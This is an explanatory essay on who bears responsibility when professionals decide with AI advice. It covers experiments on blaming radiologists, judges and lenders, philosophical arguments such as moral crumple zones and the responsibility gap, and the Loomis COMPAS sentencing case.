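Bernstein suggests that people penalise the radiologist because they think "AI is magic", and sympathise more once they know it makes errors. This fits the case where the radiologist overruled the AI. It doesn't explain the drop from 50% to a third very well, because in that case both cleared the scan, and learning that the AI is fallible should make its agreement a weaker excuse. If the error rate was low, participants may have concluded that the AI is nearly always right when it clears a scan, so clearing this one was an understandable mistake.

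When no error rates were given, the radiologist lost about one and a half times as much support for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly agreeing with it. With that ratio, under the earlier model of blame, a doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the advice until she was 60% sure it was wrong.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In 2026, Bernstein's team tested a possible remedy using the same brain case, as described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had examined it first without the AI and then again with its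 result.

According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that a similar share to the latter sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The double reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for overruling the AI.

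The reason is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but the radiologist in this experiment had overruled it. Participants may have thought that looking twice showed more care, or that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's result. Adding a third version, with two readings after the AI's result, would separate these effects.

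Double reading might also reduce blame without reducing errors. In Fogliato's study, veterinary radiologists who committed to their own findings first agreed with the AI less, even when it was right. If hospital radiologists behave the same way, double reading could lead them to dismiss more of the AI's correct flags while making those mistakes easier to defend in court.

### Would doctors judge other doctors differently?

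Lay jurors decide malpractice cases in the United States, while German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's AI. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

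| Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 where it must mean 6.07.)

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that when the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject its advice than to accept it. But a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from standard care, which people may dislike whatever the AI advised. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the AI's influence. Among US adults, the AI's support raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised them by 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and by a statistically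 uncertain 0.24 points for the standard one.

Medical training doesn't seem to stop people from giving weight to an AI's endorsement, at least when the treatment is unusual. But the physicians were more lenient overall. They all worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience testifying than court-appointed experts.

### From a written case to a verdict

Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, as Penn State explains. A written case can show whether one detail affects people's judgement, since everything else stays the same. It is much worse for predicting how often a real radiologist would lose a malpractice case, because participants read a short description alone, while jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other. A competent defence lawyer would probably also tell jurors how often the AI is wrong.

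Group decisions could make the effect larger. Suppose a jury of twelve always adopts the view most of its members held at the start. If 75% of potential jurors favour the patient, about 95% of juries will begin with a majority for the patient. If only 53% do, about 47% of juries will begin with that majority, and another 22% will begin evenly split. A difference of 22 percentage points in individual support therefore produces a difference of 48 points in the share of juries that begin with a majority for the patient.

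The experiments give decent evidence that overruling a correct AI attracts extra blame, but no reliable estimate of how this would affect verdicts. In a real trial, the extra blame could shrink before the jurors vote, for instance if an expert shows them the scan and the bleed is barely visible.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI or a colleague

Those participants knew what the radiologist and the AI had each concluded, but often nobody can say who caused a mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied such cases in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read that a two-member team at a lender had made a mistake, but not which member was at fault. One member was always human, and the partner was either a colleague or an AI. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100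 (all the human's).

| Mistake, and whose responsibility participants judged | Human paired with a colleague | Human paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: discrimination, their own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Experiment 2: falsified finances, someone else's | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Experiment 2: filing error, someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Experiment 3: loans too large to repay, their own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
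| Experiment 4: discrimination, someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Experiment 4: discrimination, their own | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The human got about 10 points more responsibility on average when the partner was an AI. (For the falsified finances, the paper gives 65.6 in one place and 64.6 in another.)

Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. People think an AI works within limits set by others, so they assume the human was free to question or change the decision. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference between the two kinds of team. This is only moderate support, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. The researchers also tested whether working with an AI threatened people's self-worth and whether people attributed less of a mind to the AI, but neither explained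 the result. They hadn't preregistered the experiments.

The paper describes participants as taking on blame against their own interests. This somewhat overstates the result of the first experiment, in which people paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half the responsibility. They shifted less of it onto the AI than people paired with a colleague shifted onto the colleague. The scale also did not let participants blame the lender or the company that built the AI.

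Other research seems to suggest the opposite. PsyPost (2023) describes experiments in which people held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active than when it was off. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports that AI input diffused users' perceived responsibility for racial bias.

The driving and lending results are compatible because the driving result compares AI assistance with no assistance, while the lending results compare it with help from a colleague. Adding an AI takes some responsibility away from the human, but less than adding a colleague does. A doctor who used to work alone might therefore be blamed less once she has AI support. If the AI replaces a second radiologist, as it often did in the Swedish breast-screening trial, the remaining radiologist might be blamed more.

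How people divide responsibility also depends on what they expect of the software. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) asked 48 people to divide responsibility between a human analyst and an AI, before and after an error. Those who believed more strongly in perfect automation gave the analyst less responsibility and the AI more at both points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI also gave it more responsibility, but only after the error. The sample was small, and the researchers measured these beliefs instead of assigning them, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern.

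In Bernstein's account, by contrast, faith in AI makes people judge the human more harshly. Both accounts could be true if the analyst had relied on the AI, because people who believe software is nearly perfect excuse those who follow it and blame those who overrule it.

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) report two experiments on bail decisions with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI and human agents about equally for the same task, but gave humans more of the responsibility that concerns the present and future rather than the past. They expected explanations from both, even when the AI only advised.

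### Judges who barely review the algorithm's advice

Before anything goes wrong, involving a human can make a decision seem fairer. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People judged decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. This difference disappeared when a human considered the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

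This was true of White and conservative participants, but among Black liberals adding a human closed only part of the gap. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which describes an earlier version of the research, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones, so Black participants did not necessarily object most to algorithms. Perhaps some of them have less confidence in human judges, so adding one reassures them less.

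*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 264 people, also found that people viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions, and thought decisions made by an AI alone were less fair.

An earlier study shows that people may accept little human review. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people about police searches, school admissions and refugee placement. In one version, an official consulted the algorithm and also analysed every case. In another, the official usually relied on the algorithm alone and analysed only some cases.

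| Who decides | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Official who always makes a separate analysis, with an algorithm | 5.20 |
| Official without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| Official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 |

People noticed how much work the official did, since they rated thorough review well above occasional review. But they thought an official who usually accepted the algorithm's answer was about as fair as one who analysed every case without it. The differences were also small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint.

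Participants preferred thorough review largely because they expected it to be more accurate, but that expectation is often wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a review of more than 100 studies which found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone.

Not all research finds that human oversight makes algorithms seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the chance to contest a decision improved perceived fairness but human oversight had no detectable effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that giving sufficiently individualised reasons largely closed the fairness gap between automated and human decisions. A defendant can read and dispute those reasons, but she usually can't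 see how carefully a judge looked at her file.

### Medical advice from a doctor and an AI

Adding a human did much less to improve how people judged medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which 2,280 people read answers to patients' questions on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. The text of each answer stayed the same, but its label attributed it to a physician, an AI, or both.

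People rated advice labeled "human + AI" as less reliable and less empathetic than advice labeled as a physician's, and no better than advice labeled as an AI's. In the second study, they were also less willing to follow it. The effects were fairly small, at around 0.3 standard deviations for reliability. The label did not significantly affect how many people saved a link to the platform that supposedly gave the advice.

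Only the joint label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had checked them. People therefore rated the advice lower when they learned how it had been produced.

The wording may explain why involving a human helped in court but not with medical advice. In the second study, the joint label described an AI chatbot whose answers a doctor revised and supplemented, which makes the doctor sound like an editor, whereas Chen's judge made the decision. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a human and an AI together more after being assured that humans would remain in charge of the decision. The studies also measured different things, reliability and procedural fairness, and advice can have one without the other.

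In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse than to an AI, but its credibility depended more on whether it seemed intuitive. A patient who judges advice this way might reject a correct but counterintuitive recommendation from either source.

### Trust that the review hasn't earned

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language that makes an AI system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without making clear what that human does. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms and let government agencies avoid accountability for the harm they cause.

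The court experiments suggest that this could work. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 bail recommendations, 200 of them wrong. A judge who spends a few seconds on each case changes ten, correcting five errors and introducing five new ones. There are still 200 wrong decisions, but much of the public may now think the procedure is as fair as one in which a judge studied every case.

Chen and colleagues warn of the same danger. Their participants weren't exactly deceived, because the description told them how little the human did. Outside an experiment, the public usually knows only that a judge made the decision. Each participant also evaluated only one procedure, according to NJB, and a brief review may sound adequate to someone who has nothing to compare it with. Showing the same people both a brief review and a thorough one would test whether they mind the difference.

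A judge could make the procedure fairer without making it more accurate by giving defendants reasons specific to their cases, but she can't do that in a few seconds. Her presence would still reassure the public. The lending experiments suggest that if a decision went badly wrong, people would hold her more responsible than if she had shared the decision with another judge.

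## Whether a system that only advises escapes responsibility for the decision

Companies that sell decision support often say that their software only informs the professional, who makes the decision. An IBM consultant, for example, said of the company's cancer treatment software that "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, quote this remark and argue that this position is unjust because it leaves the doctor to take all the blame when the software is wrong.

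The position rests on a short argument:

1. Responsibility for a decision lies with whoever makes it.
2. The system only advises, and a human makes the decision.
3. So the system carries no responsibility for the decision.

Whether the argument works depends on what "responsibility", "the system" and "makes the decision" mean.

### What each party could be responsible for

Smith and colleagues discuss a model, never used in healthcare, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data, but only because doctors treated asthmatic patients aggressively and sent them to intensive care. Suppose a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home on its advice, and the patient dies.

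Causal responsibility means having contributed to the death. Moral responsibility means being open to blame for it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the two usual conditions for blame, which are control over one's actions and a good enough understanding of their likely consequences. Someone who lacked control or understanding has an excuse, unless their own recklessness or negligence caused that lack. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. Legal responsibility is what a court can enforce, and it can exist without moral responsibility.

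| | Model | Developer | Hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Yes | Yes, by building the model | Yes, by using it for admissions | Yes, by sending the patient home |
| Moral | No | Yes, if it should have noticed the flaw | Yes, if it should have tested the model first | Yes, if she should have known the patient needed intensive care |
| Role | No | Disputed | To choose safe tools and give staff time to use them | To look after the patient |
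| Legal | No, since a court can't punish software | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

The developer's role is disputed because software companies have no established duty of care to patients and no professional regulator that could strike them off. Smith and colleagues think the companies should have such a duty because they set out to influence patients' treatment.

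### When the argument is valid

The argument is invalid as it stands, because a decision-maker's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's. To be valid, it needs the much stronger first premise that responsibility lies *only* with whoever makes the decision.

If "the system" means the model, it isn't morally responsible for the decision, and wouldn't be even if it made the decision with no human involved, because nobody can meaningfully blame or discipline a model. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, quotes the philosopher Strasser's version of this point, that tools "can only be causally responsible".

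Unlike a model, a company can answer questions, pay compensation and withdraw a product. The developer of the pneumonia model decided which records to use, how to test the model and what to promise hospitals, though it didn't decide to send this patient home. Even if providing only advice freed the developer of responsibility for the doctor's decision, the developer would still be responsible for its own decisions. The hospital would likewise be responsible for its decision to use the model for admissions.

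"Makes the decision" is also ambiguous. In a formal sense, whoever signs makes the decision, so a human nearly always does. But people sometimes sign things they had no chance to examine, so it is hard to believe that only the signer is responsible. In a fuller sense, a person makes a decision only if she weighs the evidence and could realistically have chosen otherwise. Responsibility more plausibly follows decisions of this kind, but often the human has not made the decision in this sense. The argument is persuasive mainly when people read the first premise in the fuller sense and the second in the formal one.

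### The case for one responsible person

In a better version of the argument, developers are responsible for their products, but one human must still answer for each decision, because software can't give a dead patient's family an explanation or an apology worth having. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that rules which treat AI systems as if they decided or understood things shift accountability onto a subject that doesn't exist. It proposes holding the humans who configure the system responsible, but they may not be the people who use it.

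Making one person responsible also makes it harder to shift blame. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, argue that with AI decision support, several parties could each be considered responsible. In the pneumonia case, the doctor could blame the hospital, the hospital could blame the developer, and the developer could blame the doctor. US aviation rules avoid this by making the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

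A third reason applies when someone's life or liberty is at stake. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that respect for human dignity then requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that the AI made the right one. On this view, a defendant is owed a judge who takes responsibility for jailing him, however good the risk score is.

People who work with medical AI mostly accept that the professional should have the final responsibility. In the interviews for *Bridging perspectives*, most AI experts and most health professionals took this view, though one expert said the manufacturer was responsible for defining when to use the tool. Most participants in a British study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, also thought clinicians should be ultimately responsible. But one doctor, who signs the treatment orders,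 asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong.

These are good reasons to name one person who must explain the decision, but they don't excuse everyone else. A surgeon may be in charge of an operation, but the anaesthetist still answers for the anaesthetic. The philosophers Giubilini discusses don't excuse the others either. Tigard and Di Nucci, for example, argue that doctors who rely on AI can be responsible for the results, which is compatible with developers being responsible too.

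The claim that the developer escapes responsibility is more common in industry. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes organisations that shift liability to users by putting a human in the loop, and providers that disclaim responsibility for downstream harms. A vendor's terms of use might require a doctor to verify every output. Such a term may affect who pays whom in a dispute between the hospital and the vendor, but the patient never agreed to it, and it doesn't make the outputs any easier to verify.

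### Human advisers

Human advisers usually can't escape responsibility for a decision by saying that they only advised. If a solicitor tells a client that she has six years to sue when she has three, and the client loses her claim by waiting too long, the solicitor is to blame for the loss even though the client decided to wait.

In medicine, the person taking the advice is often also an expert. Say a family doctor asks a cardiologist whether a patient can safely take a drug, and the cardiologist says yes without noticing the patient's kidney disease. If the family doctor knew about the disease and should have recognised the danger, both of them have failed the patient, and the cardiologist's mistake is no less serious because a colleague could have caught it.

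The excuse is more popular in politics, where, as Thompson (2004) observes in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, people commonly assume that government advisers have no responsibility for decisions based on their advice. Thompson rejects three defences of this assumption, which appeal to causation, intention and role. None of them would help the solicitor. The bad advice caused the loss, because the client would otherwise have sued in time. The lack of intent is no excuse, because careless people rarely intend the harm they do. And although a solicitor's role is only to advise, that role includes getting time limits right.

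Thompson suspects that different kinds of advisers need different theories, so this doesn't settle the question for software. But even the common view, as he describes it, makes an exception for advisers who act wrongly in ways the official couldn't be expected to take into account. A hidden flaw in an AI system's training data fits that exception fairly well, because a doctor can't allow for a flaw nobody has told her about.

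One person's free choice needn't end another's responsibility, though a defender of the argument might reply that the professional's free choice breaks the link between the developer and the harm. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person who causes someone else's free action by intentionally creating the conditions for it can be fully to blame for it, even if others are to blame too. Developers don't intend doctors to make mistakes, so this supports the general point but doesn't apply directly to them.

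The analogy with human advisers is imperfect because nobody fills the adviser's whole role when the advice comes from software. The cardiologist considers the patient and can answer for the advice, whereas the model's advice can be answered for only by a company that knows nothing about the patient. The company is more like the publisher of a drug reference book that prints the wrong dose. The publisher is responsible for the misprint, but not for failing to notice that a correctly printed dose would be too high for a particular patient. This supports a narrower duty than the one Smith and colleagues propose, which is to build, test and describe the product properly. Even that duty refutes the claim that only the decision-maker is responsible.

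### Does the professional really decide?

Smith and colleagues argue that doctors often can't do what the second premise requires of them. The developer tells the doctor that the system can draw conclusions she can't, but also that she must catch its mistakes. She is at fault if she follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. Because the system is opaque, she can't examine its reasoning to tell whether the advice is right. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to hold her solely responsible for an error she couldn't reasonably have detected.

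This is true of some errors but not all, because a professional who can't inspect the reasoning can sometimes still check the answer. A lawyer can look up a case without knowing how an LLM produced the citation, and a doctor can know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous without understanding the pneumonia model. The dilemma arises when the answer is as hard to check as the reasoning, as with a prediction that a defendant will miss court. Giubilini adds that human decisions are often opaque too, even to the people making them, and we still hold doctors responsible for theirs.

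Lack of time is a more serious problem for the premise. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can read at most 48. She signs all 400, but she hasn't decided at least 352 of them in the fuller sense. Whoever set the quota decided that most of the files would go unread.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, uses the term "procedural theater" for oversight in which a human stays responsible on paper but relies on the machine in practice. Spatola also blames productivity targets and managers' approval, which can make it rational for officials to accept the machine's output. Giving overseers more software may not help. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, point out that people who oversee AI systems now get recommendations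 and alerts from other systems, and that wrong recommendations might undermine the reason for having a human there.

None of this makes the software a decision-maker. When a human can't judge the advice, the real decision was probably the earlier one, when somebody at the hospital or court chose to rely on the tool in such cases.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who had only limited control over a complex automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

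One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. As the nose rose further, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

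American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. This plane still had the old ones. Elish also argues that the certification rules all but guaranteed that the pilots would be blamed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

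The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed a similar pattern. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

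Smith and colleagues argue that doctors are in the same position when developers call them the final decision-makers. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

The concept has limits, some of which Elish points out. Humans don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. Investigators had spent months on the accidents by the time they became public, and the press blamed the computer while the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish is also writing about how the public sees blame, not about legal liability, and accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't be.

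A person can be a crumple zone and still be at fault. Elish says the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. We can't show that they were blamed too much without knowing how much blame they deserved, and the concept doesn't provide that. It is most useful as a reminder to look for responsibility beyond the last person who touched the controls.

### The responsibility gap

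A crumple zone gives one person too much of the responsibility, but Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can justly be held responsible. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a machine works as the manual describes, the operator controls it and is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither of them could predict.

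One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer a great deal, even though the programmers made a sensible choice and nobody can identify a mistake.

A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote because the system was meant for places with no expert, and because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always beside it. The second reason does not always hold. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support was useful even though radiologists stayed involved. It does hold for tasks in which checking the output takes as long as doing the work, such as some legal research.

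Parts of his argument also don't apply to many of the tools that judges and doctors use. The PSA, for example, uses a fixed formula, so it doesn't learn between hearings. A model that stays fixed after release may be opaque, but its developer can still measure its error rate before selling it.

A developer can be responsible for an error rate without being able to predict any particular error. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because a low error rate doesn't guarantee that there will be no errors, but responsibility for taking a risk doesn't require a guarantee. A company that sells a diagnostic tool knowing that it is wrong in one case in 20 has chosen to expose patients to that risk. It may have a good justification, for example that doctors alone are wrong in one case in ten, but it should have to give it. Smith and colleagues make a similar point when they call the outputs of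 such systems "foreseeably unforeseeable".

Among the other replies Giubilini reviews, Köhler and colleagues argue that a tool's opacity is simply something people should consider when they decide whether to use it. Kiener separates blame from answerability, which means owing others an explanation. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if she did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and perhaps an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase she had no reason to expect behind it owes nothing, because she had no obligation to prevent the breakage. A doctor who reasonably relies on a good AI system and misses a cancer is answerable in the same way as the lorry driver.

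Others accept that gaps exist but think people can compensate for them by choosing to take responsibility, which Danaher calls "responsibilisation". Lang and colleagues want developers, doctors and others to take responsibility together. They object to the idea that a doctor has done her duty once she has used the most accurate tool available, because that tool may still not be good enough.

Answerability seems to fill most of the responsibility gap. It leaves the cases where a patient was harmed although everyone acted reasonably, so nobody is to blame. Medicine had many such cases before AI. As Matthias says about ordinary accidents, society can share the cost when nobody is at fault, for instance through insurance.

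The gap is also a problem for the original argument. If nobody had enough control to be responsible, then neither the system nor the human who supposedly made the decision is responsible.

### Sharing responsibility without shrinking it

Smith and colleagues propose that developers, doctors and hospitals share responsibility. If they owe a patient £100,000 in compensation and the developer pays £40,000, the doctor and hospital pay the other £60,000. But the developer's duties don't reduce the doctor's. Similarly, if a hospital requires both a pharmacist and a nurse to check each dose, and neither does, each has broken a whole duty, not half of one.

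The developer's duty to test the product therefore needn't reduce the doctor's duty to examine the evidence. Smith and colleagues say that the developer's responsibility doesn't relieve the doctor of hers, and that doctors shouldn't be able to blame the AI every time something goes wrong. They also say that warning users doesn't discharge the developer's duty, because the developer can foresee that doctors won't catch every error. The experiments by Vicente and Matute support this, since people who had read a general warning still made many more errors than people who worked without the AI.

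The strongest practical objection is that people may check less if they expect someone else to share the blame. The lawyer who stood to lose ten hours over a false claim had half as much reason to check it once others partly excused her. The students in Skitka's study also made as many errors when two of them shared the monitoring as when they worked alone.

The effect of sharing responsibility depends largely on whether it changes a lawyer's own penalty. A regulator can penalise her for citing a case she never opened, whatever happens to the company that supplied the citation. She then has as much reason to check as before, and the company has gained a reason to improve its product. But if the company's liability reduces what she has to pay, she has less reason to check.

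Even then, sharing responsibility could reduce the number of errors that reach patients or courts. Imagine that a tool gives 100,000 pieces of advice a year and 2% are wrong. If professionals bear all the responsibility, they catch 60% of the 2,000 errors and 800 get through. If the company shares the responsibility, it halves the number of errors, but professionals check less carefully and catch only 40%, so 600 get through. If the company only reduces the errors to 1,800, however, 1,080 get through, which is more than when professionals bore all the responsibility. We would need evidence to know which case is closer to reality, and the answer probably differs between a small firm with little money for testing and a company that can fix a fault for every hospital at once.

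Smith and colleagues point out that a doctor who is solely responsible for errors she can't detect would be justified in refusing to use the system, and patients would then lose whatever benefits it has.

### A judge who doesn't read the file

A judge follows a risk score's recommendation and sets cash bail without opening the defendant's file. The file shows that one of the two missed court dates counted in the score belongs to another man with the same name.

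The judge made the decision only in the formal sense. She is still at fault, because she could have read the file, and ignorance that comes from one's own neglect is no excuse. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this negligence. Whoever attached the wrong record to the defendant is also at fault. The developer of the score probably isn't, if the formula handled the information correctly and the report listed the factors so the court could check them.

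If nothing in the file would have changed the judge's mind, reading it would have made no difference to the defendant. She would still have failed in her role, since she owed him her own judgement. Not reading the file would make her responsible in the role sense but not the causal sense, and an investigation that starts only when someone is harmed would never discover the failure.

The court may share the blame. If it schedules a bail hearing every two minutes, it has in effect decided that judges won't read files. A judge has more power to object to this than most people who review a system's advice, so she can't blame only the timetable. An official who would lose her job for slowing down has a better excuse.

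### A lawyer who files an invented citation

The argument that a system escapes responsibility if it only advises comes closest to being right about the lawyer. Checking that a case exists takes about two minutes and doesn't require understanding LLMs. It is hard to see her as a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little control over, because she was free to check, knew or should have known that LLMs invent cases, and owed the court a brief that cited real ones.

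The developer may still be responsible for what it tells users, since it can foresee that some will trust its citations. If a chatbot warns users to check every case, the lawyer has no excuse for not checking. If a legal research company falsely advertises that it has verified every citation, she has a somewhat better reason. She remains fully responsible to the court, but the company has wronged her and her client. Her firm could also be at fault, for example if it requires associates to draft with AI and refuses to pay for the hours they spend reading cases.

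Someone who represents himself and files the same citation is less to blame. He hasn't taken on a lawyer's duties, and he may not know where to look up a case. The developer's statements to users matter more for him, because he may have no other guidance.

### A doctor overruled by hospital policy

A radiologist thinks a lung nodule looks suspicious, but the AI classifies it as benign. Under hospital policy, the AI's classification stands unless a committee grants an exception, and the committee refuses. The patient goes home and turns out to have cancer.

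The second premise is false here, because the hospital made the decision through its policy and its committee. If it records the radiologist as the final decision-maker because her name is on the report, it is using her as a crumple zone. The hospital might still have a defence. If the AI is right in most such disagreements, the policy may save more patients than it harms. But the hospital has to make that defence itself, and it should explain why it didn't order a follow-up scan, a cheap precaution. The developer has to answer for any accuracy figures the hospital relied on in adopting the policy.

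Most pressure to use an AI system still leaves a doctor able to refuse. Smith and colleagues describe a doctor whose hospital has bought a system on official advice, whose insurer expects her to use it and whose patient wants her to. Each of these makes refusing harder, which they count as a limit on how freely she acts. They note that the developer has no such excuse, because nobody forced it to sell the system. If the policy only requires the doctor to write a paragraph whenever she overrides the AI, her excuse is weak, because writing a paragraph is little work compared with the harm of missing a cancer.

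The overruled radiologist also keeps some duties. She should record her disagreement and make sure the patient hears about it, so he can ask for a scan elsewhere. And if the policy required something plainly dangerous, such as sending home an asthmatic patient with severe pneumonia, she should refuse.

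## How the law divides responsibility between adviser and decision-maker

Nobody can sue a model, so legal responsibility for bad advice falls on the companies and people that make or use it. The law has no single principle for dividing responsibility among them. Some rules place lighter duties on a developer when a professional has the final say, on the assumption that the professional will examine the advice. Under other rules, responsibility depends on how much the advice influenced the decision, or on whether the product was safe, regardless of who signed off on the decision.

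### Secret scores in sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. He scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

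Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS risk scores in his sentencing, partly because the tool's maker, Northpointe, treated its method of weighting the factors as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges can't use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges, among other things, that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

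It is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed these limits. The trial judge said later that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. The judge may well have been right, but judges can't observe what sentence they would have given without a score they have already seen, which is why the Dane County researchers hid the score in half of their cases. Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve the problem, because most people facing prison have a serious offence or a long record, and a judge influenced by the score can sincerely cite those instead.

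In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because there is no point in considering a score that never changes a sentence. If the score tips a close case towards prison, the outcome depended on it, even though the judge weighed other factors too.

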